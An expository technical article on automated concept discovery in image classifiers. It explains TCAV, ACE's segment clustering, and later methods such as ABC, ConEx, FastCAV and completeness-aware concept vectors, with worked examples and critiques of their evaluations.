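# Automated Concept Discovery in Convolutional Networks: From Clustering Image Segments to Optimising Concept Vectors

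## Concept vectors and the task of finding them automatically

Automated concept discovery is a group of methods for explaining how a trained image classifier reaches its decisions. Most of these classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image's pixels through a series of layers and output a score for each class, such as "zebra" or "police van". Each layer produces long lists of numbers, and certain directions in the space of those numbers correspond to things people recognise, such as stripes, wheels or grass. The methods look for these directions without needing labelled examples of the concepts. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which cuts images into segments and clusters them. ACE was the starting point for most later methods, which mostly drop the clustering and find the directions by optimising a specified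 quantity.

Before concept-based explanations, the usual tool was the heatmap, which colours the pixels that weighed most in a decision. A heatmap shows where the network responds, but not to what. A bright patch over a cat's ear could mean the shape of the ear, the fur, or the edge against the background. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested heatmaps on 50 online workers. The networks were trained on pictures with captions written on them, and the workers rated how much the picture and the caption each mattered to the network. Using the heatmaps, they reached the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

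### From an image to a grid of vectors

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input. At each position, a filter multiplies the input values it covers by its weights and adds up the products, and a further step sets negative sums to zero. A layer with 512 filters therefore produces 512 numbers at each position.

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes a convenient example, the network now known as VGG-16. The network takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels. Its convolutions do not change the grid's size, but each of its five pooling layers halves the width and height by keeping only the largest value in every 2 × 2 block, so the side shrinks from 224 to 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7. The result is a grid of 7 × 7 positions with 512 numbers at each, or 25,088 in all. Each position corresponds to a patch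 of 32 × 32 pixels, although its numbers depend on a wider area because every convolution also uses neighbouring positions. The 512 numbers at one position form an activation vector, and the space of all such vectors is the layer's activation space.

Three more layers then turn the grid into 1000 class scores. This gives a natural place to cut the network in two. The encoder $g$ is everything before the cut and the head $h$ everything after it, so that

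$$f(x) = h(g(x)).$$

The network can also be cut at other layers. Kim and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify colours from the activations of almost any layer, but identified objects and people better from those of later layers.

An image's vector can also be defined in different ways. Kim and colleagues flatten the grid into a list, which for VGG-16 has 25,088 dimensions. Other methods take each grid position separately or average over the positions, and both approaches give vectors of 512 dimensions. Flattening requires more computation in larger networks. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) count 100,352 dimensions after the last convolution of ResNet50, a common classifier. Averaging requires little computation but discards information about where things are in the image.

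### Why a direction and not a neuron

Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argue in *Net2Vec* that there are too many concepts for each to have its own neuron, which in a convolutional layer means its own filter. A layer has a few hundred filters, and a network that processes ordinary photographs probably needs to distinguish many more concepts than that. The paper's test data alone, a labelled collection called BRODEN, covers 1197 concepts.

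For each concept, they then compared the single filter that best picked it out in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, with a weighted combination of all the filters in the same layer. In the last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well as the best filter for 88.1% of concepts at detecting whether the concept was in the image, and for 75.7% at marking its pixels. Of the 133 exceptions in the detection task, 103 had 20 or fewer training examples, so overfitting seems a likelier explanation than these concepts having their own filters. For most categories, detection accuracy stopped improving once the combination included around 50 filters.

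A single filter can also respond to several concepts. One filter in the last layer responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which are related concepts. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) cites neurons that respond to both cats and the fronts of cars, which are unrelated. Neurons that respond to several concepts are called polysemantic.

A weighted combination of filters defines a direction in activation space. For an activation vector $a$ and weights $w$, the combination is the dot product $w \cdot a = \sum_k w_k a_k$, which measures how far $a$ extends along $w$. A single filter, or neuron, is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so a search over directions includes every neuron as well as combinations of them. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports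 that some of these combinations score higher than individual neurons on an automated measure of interpretability.

The common explanation for why a network would store concepts this way is superposition. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 directions exactly at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly so. A network can therefore represent extra features, with a little interference between them. The broader assumption that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it remains unproven. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) points out that a method can find many nearly perpendicular directions, with only a few active at a time, without any guarantee that a person would recognise any of them.

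### TCAV: testing a concept that someone has labelled

Concept discovery starts from a supervised method called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues proposed as an alternative to heatmaps. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to the class "zebra". She collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the encoder, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector $v$ is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary in activation space and points to the striped side.

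Schmalwasser and colleagues get nearly the same vector without a classifier by drawing an arrow from the average of all the activations to the average for the concept examples. This method was up to 63.6 times faster in their tests, and it is perhaps the easiest way to picture a concept vector.

The next step uses the head. Take a zebra image $x$, nudge its activation $g(x)$ a tiny distance $\epsilon$ along $v$, and see whether the zebra score goes up. With $h_k$ for the score of class $k$, the rate of change is the directional derivative

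$$S_k(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(g(x) + \epsilon v) - h_k(g(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(g(x)) \cdot v.$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images $X_k$ for which this number is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}_k = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

With 50 zebra images, 40 of which have a positive derivative, the score is 40/50 = 0.8.

The score depends only on the signs of the derivatives, not their sizes. If the 40 positive derivatives are 0.01 each and the 10 negative ones are −2 each, the score is still 0.8, but the average derivative is about −0.39, so on average a step towards "striped" lowers the network's output for "zebra". Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the sizes instead, and *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) does so with a "magnitude" version that averages the derivatives over the images.

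Any set of random pictures also yields a concept vector, so a score of 0.8 is weak evidence until it is compared with what a meaningless vector would score. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector many times, typically 500, against different random pictures, and keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. Using this test, they rejected a high score for "dotted" on zebras in one layer of GoogLeNet.

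The networks trained on captioned pictures allow TCAV to be tested against a known answer, because removing the captions shows what each network relied on. If a network's accuracy holds up without them, it was using the picture. For cabs, accuracy held up, and TCAV ranked the picture above the caption. For cucumbers, what the networks relied on varied, and the TCAV scores varied accordingly.

A high TCAV score may reflect a correlation in the images rather than a concept the network uses, and this weakness carries over to vectors found automatically. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, imagine a network that uses only colour, and data in which 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. The vector for "cat" may then lie close to the vector for "white", so "cat" can get a high score even though the network responds only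 to colour.

### What discovery has to solve

TCAV tests concepts that somebody has already thought of and collected pictures for. Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more for the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried, but an earlier visualisation of what a network had learned about dumbbells had already shown one with an arm attached. Without a hint like that, few people would think to gather photographs of arms to study dumbbells.

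Ghorbani and colleagues' main complaint about the supervised approach is that the list of concepts one could test is endless, and people may pick the wrong ones. Yeh and colleagues add that an analyst can find several concepts relevant to a class but miss the one that matters most to the model's prediction, and the TCAV scores would not show that it was missing. Labelling also costs money, but I would guess that this is the lesser problem, because a larger budget pays for more labels without helping anyone choose which concepts to label.

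### Three choices in every method

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) divides all such methods into two steps, extracting the concepts and then scoring their importance. *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* (2023) treats the choice of which representation to extract the concepts from as a separate, third decision for the method's designer.

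One design choice is which pieces of the image to embed, that is, to run through the encoder. ACE embeds segments, each enlarged to the size of a full picture. A method can also embed square crops, or leave the image whole and treat the 49 grid positions as its pieces. Segments are easy to show to people, but a small piece of tyre enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels is unlike the photographs the network learned from. Grid positions avoid this problem but have vaguer edges. The designer also decides whether to take the pieces from one class, which gives class-specific concepts, or from all classes, which gives shared ones.

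Methods also differ in the criterion they use to fit the vectors. Clustering places each vector at the centre of a group of similar activations. Other methods optimise the vectors for an explanation objective, such as reconstructing the activations or recovering the network's prediction.

Importance needs a separate measure, because a concept can be prominent in the activations but irrelevant to the network's prediction. In an example from Fel and colleagues, a "grass" vector may help a lot in reconstructing the activations for pictures of a St Bernard on a lawn, even though the network makes little use of it in classifying the dog. One possible measure is the TCAV score, and another is how far the class score falls when the concept is removed.

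The three choices can largely be made independently. Ghorbani and colleagues state that another importance score could replace TCAV in ACE. So when a new method changes all three and outperforms an old one, the result alone does not show that the new criterion caused the improvement.

### How to tell whether the concepts are any good

Reconstruction error is the distance between the original activations and those rebuilt from the concepts alone. For concept vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$ and an image $x$ with coordinates $u_1, \dots, u_m$, the rebuilt activation is $u_1 v_1 + \dots + u_m v_m$, and the error is usually its squared distance from $g(x)$. This error treats all differences in activation alike, whether or not the head uses them.

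Completeness is how well the network's output can be recovered from the concept scores alone, and it depends on whether "output" means the predicted class or the class scores. For example, a network might give an image 9.0 for "zebra" and 4.0 for "horse", while the scores recovered from the concepts are 4.2 and 4.0. Accuracy is unaffected because "zebra" still has the highest score, but comparing the class scores shows that its lead has fallen from 5.0 to 0.2.

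Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reproduces what the network computes, whether or not people find it readable. Checking it requires a surrogate, a rule that computes an output from the explanation alone. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, want the surrogate to be simple, because it represents the arithmetic a reader would have to do to get from the concepts to the prediction. They also want it to use the reported importance numbers, because a set of concept vectors can be complete even when those numbers are wrong.

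Coherence concerns the human side: the examples of one concept should look alike to people and differ from those of other concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues tested it by showing people six image segments, five from one concept and one intruder, and asking them to find the intruder. (Papers on sparse autoencoders also use the word for how similar the concept vectors are to each other, which is a different thing.)

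To test a ranking of concepts by importance, researchers delete or add the concepts one at a time, most important first, and rerun the network after each step to measure its accuracy or class score. An addition test starts from an empty picture or an empty list of coordinates. If the ranking is right, performance should drop sharply early in a deletion test and recover early in an addition test. Ghorbani and colleagues use these tests to look for the smallest set of concepts that is enough for a correct prediction and the smallest set whose removal makes the prediction wrong.

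A concept can be removed in several ways. ACE paints the concept's pixels grey. Other methods fill the region with plausible surroundings, or mask it so that the network ignores it. Another option is to edit the coordinates instead of the image. With $u = (3, 1, 0.5)$, deleting the first concept gives $(0, 1, 0.5)$, and the head then computes its scores from the activation rebuilt from these coordinates. Kumar and Ahuja doubt that any of these methods removes one concept without disturbing the others.

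## ACE: clustering image segments

Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE) takes a trained classifier and some images of one class, and returns sets of image pieces. Each set illustrates one concept and comes with a TCAV score. Ghorbani and colleagues built ACE to do the work of a person who would cut every meaningful piece out of the images, group the pieces and discard those that fit no group. ACE cuts up the images with an algorithm that uses only colour and position, then groups the pieces by the distances between their activations in the network.

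Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They picked 100 of these classes at random and ran ACE on 50 training images from each. They chose 50 because TCAV can work with as few as 10 to 20 examples of a concept, and the concepts of a class probably appear in most of its images.

Ghorbani and colleagues wanted concepts to satisfy three requirements. Each example of a concept should be meaningful on its own, as a patch of stripes is but a single pixel is not. The examples of one concept should be coherent, and the network should need the concept to make a correct prediction. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper found these requirements ill-defined and thought the first two could conflict, since "car" is a meaningful concept but cars can look very different from one another. In effect, ACE favours coherence, because it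 groups segments only by their similarity in activation space. If the front and the side of a car have very different activations, ACE treats them as two concepts or finds no concept at all.

### Cutting and embedding the segments

The cutting algorithm is SLIC, short for simple linear iterative clustering. SLIC describes each pixel by five numbers, three for its colour and two for its position. It places a chosen number of centres on a regular grid, assigns each pixel to the closest centre nearby, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats. The distance between a pixel and a centre is

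$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2},$$

where $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ the distance across the image, $S$ the spacing of the grid and $m$ a constant. A large $m$ gives compact, nearly square segments, and a small $m$ gives segments that follow edges more closely.

ACE runs SLIC on each image three times, with targets of 15, 50 and 80 segments. In a 299 × 299 pixel image, the input size of Inception-V3, the average segment has the area of a square about 77, 42 or 33 pixels wide. The large segments can hold a whole object, and the smaller ones hold parts and textures. Each pixel appears in three segments, one from each run. Every image yields about 145 segments, so a class of 50 images yields about 7,250.

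Neural networks that label every pixel with an object would give cleaner segments, but Ghorbani and colleagues used SLIC instead because such networks need more computation and mostly work at a single resolution. As a result, some segments show nothing recognisable and others combine several things.

ACE next passes each segment through the encoder, which accepts only images of a fixed size. According to the paper's main text, ACE resizes the segment to the full input size, ignoring its proportions, but according to the appendix, it pads the segment with a grey value of 117.5, which Inception-V3 treats as zero. If ACE does only one of these, the choice greatly changes the encoder's input. A small wheel would fill the image after resizing but be surrounded by grey after padding.

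The descriptions are consistent if ACE fills the rest of the segment's bounding box with grey and then stretches the box. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) supports this reading, since it describes ACE as cropping segments to their bounding boxes and rescaling them. A segment 33 pixels wide would then grow about ninefold in each direction.

ACE takes the activations from "mixed_8", one of the last layers. Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers and chose this one as a compromise, because earlier layers are better at matching textures and colours and later ones are better at matching objects. They relied on earlier research which found that the distance between two images' activations in the final layers of networks like this is a good guide to how similar the images look to people.

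### Grouping the segments with k-means

To sort the segments into groups, ACE uses k-means, which looks for $K$ centres $c_1, \dots, c_K$ that make the total squared distance from each activation $a_i$ to its nearest centre as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{k} \lVert a_i - c_k \rVert^2.$$

The algorithm starts from a guess at the centres. It assigns each activation to its nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average of the activations assigned to it. It repeats these two steps until the assignments no longer change.

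Suppose five segments each have a single number as their activation: 1, 2, 3, 10 and 12. With $K = 2$ and starting centres at 1 and 2, the first round puts 1 in its own group and the other four numbers in the second, so the centres move to 1 and 6.75. The numbers 2 and 3 are now closer to the first centre, so they change groups. The centres move to 2 and 11, and the groups stop changing. The total squared distance from the numbers to their centres has fallen from 74.75 after the first round to 4.

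No round of k-means can increase the total squared distance from the activations to their group centres, but a different starting guess can lead to a worse grouping. K-means also assigns each activation to exactly one group, which makes it a very restricted form of dictionary learning, which normally represents an activation as a mixture of several vectors.

The user has to choose $K$ in advance, and Ghorbani and colleagues used 25. They also tried affinity propagation, which determines the number of clusters from the data. It usually produced between 30 and 70 clusters, which they then had to merge. They report that k-means gave the best results but do not say what measure they used.

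### Which clusters count as concepts

k-means puts every segment in some cluster, including the segments that show nothing in particular. ACE therefore keeps only the 40 segments nearest each centre. Ghorbani and colleagues reason that a segment far from its centre is either meaningless or an example of something too rare in the class to form a cluster. Asphalt appears in almost every picture of a police van and gets its own cluster, while the grass in a single picture does not.

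ACE then drops clusters that come from only a few images or have very few members. It keeps a cluster that meets any of three conditions. The table applies these conditions to a hypothetical cluster of 64 tyre segments from 18 of the 50 images.

| Condition | Threshold with 50 images | Tyre cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Segments come from more than half of the images | 26 images | Fails (18) |
| Segments come from more than a quarter of the images, and there are more segments than images | 13 images and 51 segments | Passes (18 and 64) |
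| There are more than twice as many segments as images | 101 segments | Fails (64) |

The tyre cluster meets the second condition, so ACE keeps it. The appendix describes the trimming to 40 segments before these conditions, but ACE must count the segments before trimming. Otherwise no cluster would have more than 40, and the two conditions that require at least 51 and 101 segments could never be met. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* also supports this reading, because it keeps clusters of more than 50 segments and cites ACE as the precedent.

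The third condition sets no minimum number of images. One photograph yields about 145 segments, so two pictures with large lawns could supply 101 pieces of grass. The rule against clusters from only a few images should remove such a cluster, but the paper does not define "a few".

For each surviving cluster, ACE runs TCAV with the cluster's segments in place of examples collected by a person. The concept vector therefore comes from TCAV's linear classifiers, not from the cluster's centre, which ACE uses only to choose which segments to keep.

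### What people recognised

Ghorbani and colleagues gave the odd-one-out test to 30 people. After four practice questions, each person answered 15 questions about ACE's concepts and 15 about concepts from BRODEN, the hand-labelled collection. On average, they found the odd one out in 14.9 of 15 questions (99%) for ACE's concepts and 14.6 of 15 (97%) for the hand-labelled ones. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

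The test shows that people have little trouble seeing what ACE's examples have in common. The trimming probably helps, because it leaves only the most typical segments of each cluster. Both results are too close to 100% to show which set is more coherent.

In a second questionnaire, 30 people saw four segments from one concept next to four random segments from the same class, and chose the more meaningful set. They chose the concept 95.6% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. But a person could get this right just by choosing the four segments that match, so the test measures coherence as much as meaning.

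The participants also described their choice in one word, which is a better test of meaning. On average, 56% of them used the most common word for a concept or a synonym of it. This figure probably understates their agreement, because some people seem to have described the same thing at different levels of detail. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Still, only 77% on average used one of the two most common words.

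A later study suggests that ACE's concepts are harder to tell apart when they come from the same class. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, showed 58 people images with one concept highlighted and asked them to pick the matching concept from five candidates, all from one class. With ACE's concepts, they were right 58% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This is far below the 99%, although the study used a different network (ResNet50) and a different task. An analyst reading a list of concepts for one class is in much the same position as these participants.

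### Whether the network relies on the concepts

For the deletion and addition tests, Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 new images from the same 100 classes. They segmented each image as before and assigned each segment to the concept whose examples it most resembled. Deleting the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. When they showed the network only those five concepts, its accuracy reached roughly 80% of the original level.

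They also plotted the results for random and reversed orders, since deleting parts of an image can harm a prediction whatever those parts show. But they measured deletions by the number of concepts rather than pixels. A concept that covers half the picture will usually do more damage when deleted than one in a corner, even if the two have the same TCAV score. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* accounts for this by plotting accuracy against the percentage of pixels deleted.

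Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether the network could recognise a class from its concepts without their usual arrangement. For each class, they made 100 images by scattering examples of the four most important concepts over a blank background. The network classified more than 80% of these images correctly in 20 classes, including "zebra" and "liner", and more than 40% in over half of the classes. These results are far above chance, which is 0.1% for a random guess among 1,000 classes (the paper gives 0.001%).

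The experiment fits with other research, which found that similar networks rely heavily on texture and can classify images from small local patches. It is weaker evidence for the TCAV ranking, because the paper reports no comparison with images made from less important concepts.

In the best-known finding, the highest-scoring concept for the basketball class was the players' jerseys, with the ball scoring lower. Ghorbani and colleagues looked through 50 training images of basketball and found a jersey in 48 of them. A high TCAV score alone could reflect this correlation in the images even if the network did not use jerseys. However, the network also classified scattered images made of jersey pieces as basketball, which is some independent evidence that it does use them.

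Other results were closer to what a person would expect. The lettering on a police van mattered, but the asphalt under it did not. For carousels, the lights mattered more than the seats.

### Grey backgrounds and stretched pieces

An ACE concept is a set of segments from real photographs, so the examples a reader sees are the ones that define the concept. Methods based on optimisation have to connect their concepts to examples in some other way. ACE also leaves the network unchanged and trains only the small classifiers that TCAV needs.

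ACE stretches each segment and surrounds it with grey before passing it to the network, so part of the resulting activation may come from the grey or from the segment's outline. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measure works best for networks that tolerate changes of scale and proportion, but they judge from their results that the stretching works well enough.

*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* measured the harm within its own method, HU-MCD, which cuts out segments with the Segment Anything Model. It compared three ways of putting a segment through the network:

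- leaving the segment at its original size and painting everything else grey
- cropping and stretching the segment, as ACE does
- masking, which carries only the segment and its immediate surroundings through the network

Masking performed best in deletion and insertion tests on ten ImageNet classes. The two grey versions performed about equally, which is surprising because a small segment left at its original size gives the network a mostly grey input. Cropping removes much of that grey but distorts the segment's size and shape, and the two effects seem to cancel out.

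Two recent methods avoid the problem in different ways. In 2026, Bianchi, Campi and colleagues proposed Activation-Based Concepts (ABC) in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*. ABC cuts rectangles out of the photograph, so it needs no filling. It then passes the rectangles through a version of the network that accepts images of any size, so it doesn't need to stretch them either. The drawback is that a rectangle around a wheel also contains some of the road.

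ConEx, also from 2026, keeps the segment's irregular outline and masks out activations from outside it at every layer. This sharp cutoff could create a false edge, so in the first layer ConEx fills the pixels just outside the boundary with the average of their neighbours inside it.

Elisha and colleagues also tested how much their way of building concept vectors contributes by replacing it with ACE's procedure and leaving the rest of ConEx unchanged. On ResNet50, the score in a pixel insertion test fell from 59.21 to 57.45, and the score in a deletion test, where lower is better, rose from 8.34 to 9.58. ACE's procedure therefore does somewhat worse, but the swap changes both how segments enter the network and how the vector is computed from their activations, so the results don't show how much each change matters.

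### Too many clusters, or too few

Trimming leaves at most 25 × 40 = 1,000 of the roughly 7,250 segments, so ACE discards at least 86% of them. Many of the discarded segments are near-copies of ones it keeps, because the three resolutions overlap. Others may belong to concepts too rare to form a cluster, though such a concept can still determine the prediction for the few images that contain it.

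A fixed $K$ also causes problems. K-means merges different things if $K$ is too small and splits one thing into several if it is too large. In an example from Ghorbani and colleagues, ACE found three ocean surfaces, wavy, calm and shiny, and gave them similarly high scores. They leave open whether the network represents these surfaces differently or ACE should have merged them. They also found some incoherent concepts, though none among the five most important for any of the 100 classes. They suggest that tuning the settings for each class could improve ACE, since a natural landscape may contain fewer concepts than a city street.

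Running ACE on many classes produces more duplicate concepts. In *ConceptExplainer*, Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) ran it on 143 ImageNet classes with $K = 10$ and got 1,211 concepts. They then clustered the concepts themselves to make the collection manageable, because similar ones recurred across classes, such as a snowy background for both huskies and wolves.

For the class "tiger cat", many of the concepts looked like random patches, and the lowest-scoring one was tiger stripes. Several images labelled "tiger cat" actually showed tigers. Huang and colleagues found these errors by opening 11 "tiger cat" images that the network had classified as tigers, and looked at the concepts only afterwards.

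ABC tries to reduce both the waste and the duplicates. Bianchi and colleagues object that SLIC ignores what the network responds to when it divides an image. ABC starts from the responses of the filters in the last convolutional layer, groups similar responses and averages each group, which gives three to eight maps per image. It then applies SLIC to these maps instead of the photograph. From each map it takes the one segment that best covers the most active area, and crops the rectangle around that segment from the photograph. Each image contributes three to eight pieces, compared with about 145 in ACE, but ABC uses 500 images per class.

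ABC groups the pieces using non-negative matrix factorisation instead of k-means, so it can describe one piece as a mixture of several concepts. In the experiments, it tried every number of concepts from 7 to 20 and kept the number that made the examples of each concept most similar on average. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between activation vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. ABC then drops concepts whose examples have an average similarity below 0.5 and merges concepts whose vectors have a similarity above 0.85. For volcanoes in VGG-16, this removed one confusing concept and merged two that both showed clouds and smoke. Most classes ended up with 4 to 12 concepts.

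The user no longer has to choose $K$, but the method still requires choosing the values 0.5 and 0.85. Bianchi and colleagues set both by looking at the results, which they list among the method's limitations.

Bianchi and colleagues tested the concepts on 216 people, who saw an example image and chose which of three groups of five images showed the same concept. Participants scored 94.91% with ABC and 69.33% with *CRAFT* (2023), a method that takes random square crops and also uses matrix factorisation. The comparison provides little evidence about k-means, since neither method uses it. It also favours ABC because ABC removes duplicate concepts, while CRAFT produced its default of ten per class, some of which overlapped. Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping options may have confused participants.

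In a deletion test on 5,000 images, the class score fell similarly for both methods, although removing ABC's top concept caused a larger drop than removing CRAFT's. So ABC's clearest gain is that people understand its concepts better, while the evidence that it describes the network more accurately is much weaker.

### Concepts that arrive with names

ConEx drops the clustering. A language model, GPT-4o, proposes visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill. A second model, GroundedSAM, searches the images for each attribute and outlines any matches. ConEx keeps an attribute only if it appears in at least 15% of the class's images and its outlined regions overlap sufficiently with the object the class is named after. Elisha and colleagues obtained 3,602 named concepts for ImageNet this way.

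In a human study by Elisha and colleagues, people matched ConEx's concepts correctly 72% of the time, compared with 58% for ACE. Elisha and colleagues also repeated ACE's addition and deletion tests on 1,000 images. On ResNet50, ConEx scored 51.20 for addition and ACE scored 44.89. For deletion, where lower is better, ConEx scored 8.74 and ACE scored 10.82.

Part of this gap may come from the importance scores. ACE ranked its concepts by TCAV, which gives one ranking for the whole class, while the test used a separate ranking for each image where a method could supply one. Elisha and colleagues also report that ConEx does better on two measures of vector quality. They designed these measures themselves and applied them to segments embedded the way ConEx does it, so this result is less informative than the human study.

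More seriously, ConEx gives up much of what made ACE useful. ACE found the jerseys without anyone suggesting them, whereas ConEx can find a concept only if the language model proposes it. Its overlap requirement also favours parts of the object over the surroundings, so it counts against a jersey, which is not part of a basketball, even if the language model suggests one. If the network relies on an accidental correlation, an accurate explanation should include it, but Elisha and colleagues hope that concepts which make sense to people will reduce the influence of such correlations on the explanation.

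### The cost of the concept vectors

TCAV needs many vectors for each concept, one for every set of random images. Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019) recommend more than 20 sets in *ACE*, the instructions for their released code, and give an example with 40. With 25 clusters and 40 sets, a single class can require up to 1,000 classifiers.

FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, reduces this computing time by using averages instead of a classifier. For Inception-V3, computing one vector took an average of 44.7 seconds with a classifier and 0.4 seconds with FastCAV. At those speeds, 1,000 vectors would take more than 12 hours with a classifier and less than 7 minutes with FastCAV.

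The two methods' vectors pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.90. FastCAV's vectors were also more stable. When Schmalwasser and colleagues changed the random images, FastCAV's vectors for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.80 with each other, compared with 0.34 for the classifier's vectors. Unstable vectors make ACE's TCAV scores vary from run to run.

The theoretical justification is narrower than these results. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that FastCAV matches Fisher's discriminant, a standard linear classifier, if the activations of both groups follow normal distributions that spread equally in all directions. They call these assumptions strong.

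The FastCAV paper tested the method inside ACE only by comparing examples. For the lionfish class, FastCAV and the classifier both ranked a striped concept as the most important, with TCAV scores of 0.78 and 0.73 respectively. The paper recommends at least 60 examples per concept, more than the 40 that ACE keeps. Like FastCAV, ABC and ConEx compute their vectors from differences between averages, so ACE's recent successors have largely dropped the classifier.

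### The prediction comes last

ACE finds concepts without using the head $h$. SLIC segments the images using their pixels, and k-means clusters the segments using the encoder's activations. TCAV then uses the head to rank the resulting concepts, but it cannot add a concept that the clustering missed.

An invented example shows how k-means can miss a concept that the head uses. Suppose four segments have the activations (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), where the first number reflects the background and the second reflects stripes. The head computes the zebra score as five times the second number, so the background has no effect. With $K = 2$, k-means can group the segments by background, with centres at (10, 0) and (−10, 0) and a total squared distance of 4. Grouping them by stripes, with centres at (0, 1) and (0, −1), would give a total of 400. The background grouping is therefore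 better by the k-means criterion, but it is useless for explaining the zebra score because each cluster contains one segment with stripes and one without. No later step can separate them.

ABC uses the network's activations when it cuts images into segments, so fewer segments come from regions that the network barely responds to. Bianchi and colleagues describe the regions it leaves out as ones the network does not use in its predictions, but a region can produce strong activations that the head ignores, like the background in this example. ConEx selects concepts by how often and where they appear, and it too uses the class scores only afterwards.

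## Completeness: optimising vectors to recover the prediction

ACE uses the head $h$ only to rank its concepts. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) uses the head to find concepts. Its method tries to recover the network's prediction from a set of concept vectors alone, and adjusts the vectors by gradient descent until the recovery works well. It finds one set of concepts shared by all classes, whereas ACE finds a separate set for each class.

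### Scoring an image on its concepts

The method leaves the image whole and treats each position in the activation grid as a patch, which gives 49 patches per image for VGG-16. According to Yeh and colleagues, each patch covers 164 × 164 pixels, more than half of a 224 × 224 image.

Let $a_t$ be the activation vector at position $t$ and $v_1, \dots, v_m$ the concept vectors, all scaled to length 1. The dot product $a_t \cdot v_j$ is then the cosine of the angle between patch and concept. Yeh and colleagues reason that a low value means only that the patch does not show the concept, and that differences between low values mean nothing. They therefore set every product below a threshold $\beta$ to zero, and scale the resulting $m$ numbers to length 1:

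$$u_{t,j} = \begin{cases} a_t \cdot v_j & \text{if } a_t \cdot v_j \ge \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad s_t = \frac{u_t}{\lVert u_t \rVert}.$$

Suppose a patch's products with three concepts are (0.3, 0.1, 0.4) and $\beta$ is 0.2. The threshold changes them to (0.3, 0, 0.4), and dividing by the length, 0.5, gives scores of (0.6, 0, 0.8). A patch with products of (0.6, 0.1, 0.8) would get the same scores, although it matches the first and third concepts twice as well, because the division keeps only the proportions between the products that pass the threshold.

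The concept scores of the whole image, $s(x)$, are the scores of all its patches in one list. With five concepts, VGG-16's 25,088 activations shrink to 49 × 5 = 245 scores.

### The completeness score

The head cannot read 245 scores, because it expects 25,088 activations. Yeh and colleagues therefore train a map $\psi$ that turns concept scores back into activations, and feed the result to the original head. In their experiments $\psi$ is a small neural network with two layers and 500 hidden units. The recovered prediction is $h(\psi(s(x)))$, and the completeness of a set of concepts is

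$$\eta(v_1, \dots, v_m) = \frac{\sup_\psi P\big[y = \arg\max_k h_k(\psi(s(x)))\big] - r}{P\big[y = \arg\max_k f_k(x)\big] - r}.$$

Here $y$ is the image's correct label, $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $\sup_\psi$ means that the score uses the best possible map. The numerator is how much more accurate the recovered predictions are than guessing on held-out images, and the denominator is the same difference for the network itself. If a network with ten classes is right 90% of the time and the recovered predictions are right 70% of the time, completeness is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. Any trained map gives only a lower bound on completeness, since a better map might recover more.

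This is completeness measured on accuracy, and accuracy against the correct labels, not against the network's own answers. If the network and the recovered version each misclassify 10% of the images, but different ones, completeness is 1 even though they disagree on 20% of the images. (Later methods such as HU-MCD measure completeness on class scores.)

A simpler design would train a new network to predict classes directly from concept scores. Yeh and colleagues instead use $\psi$ to map the scores back to activation space. They give two reasons: the measure then depends on the network under study, whose head makes the prediction, and only $\psi$ needs training.

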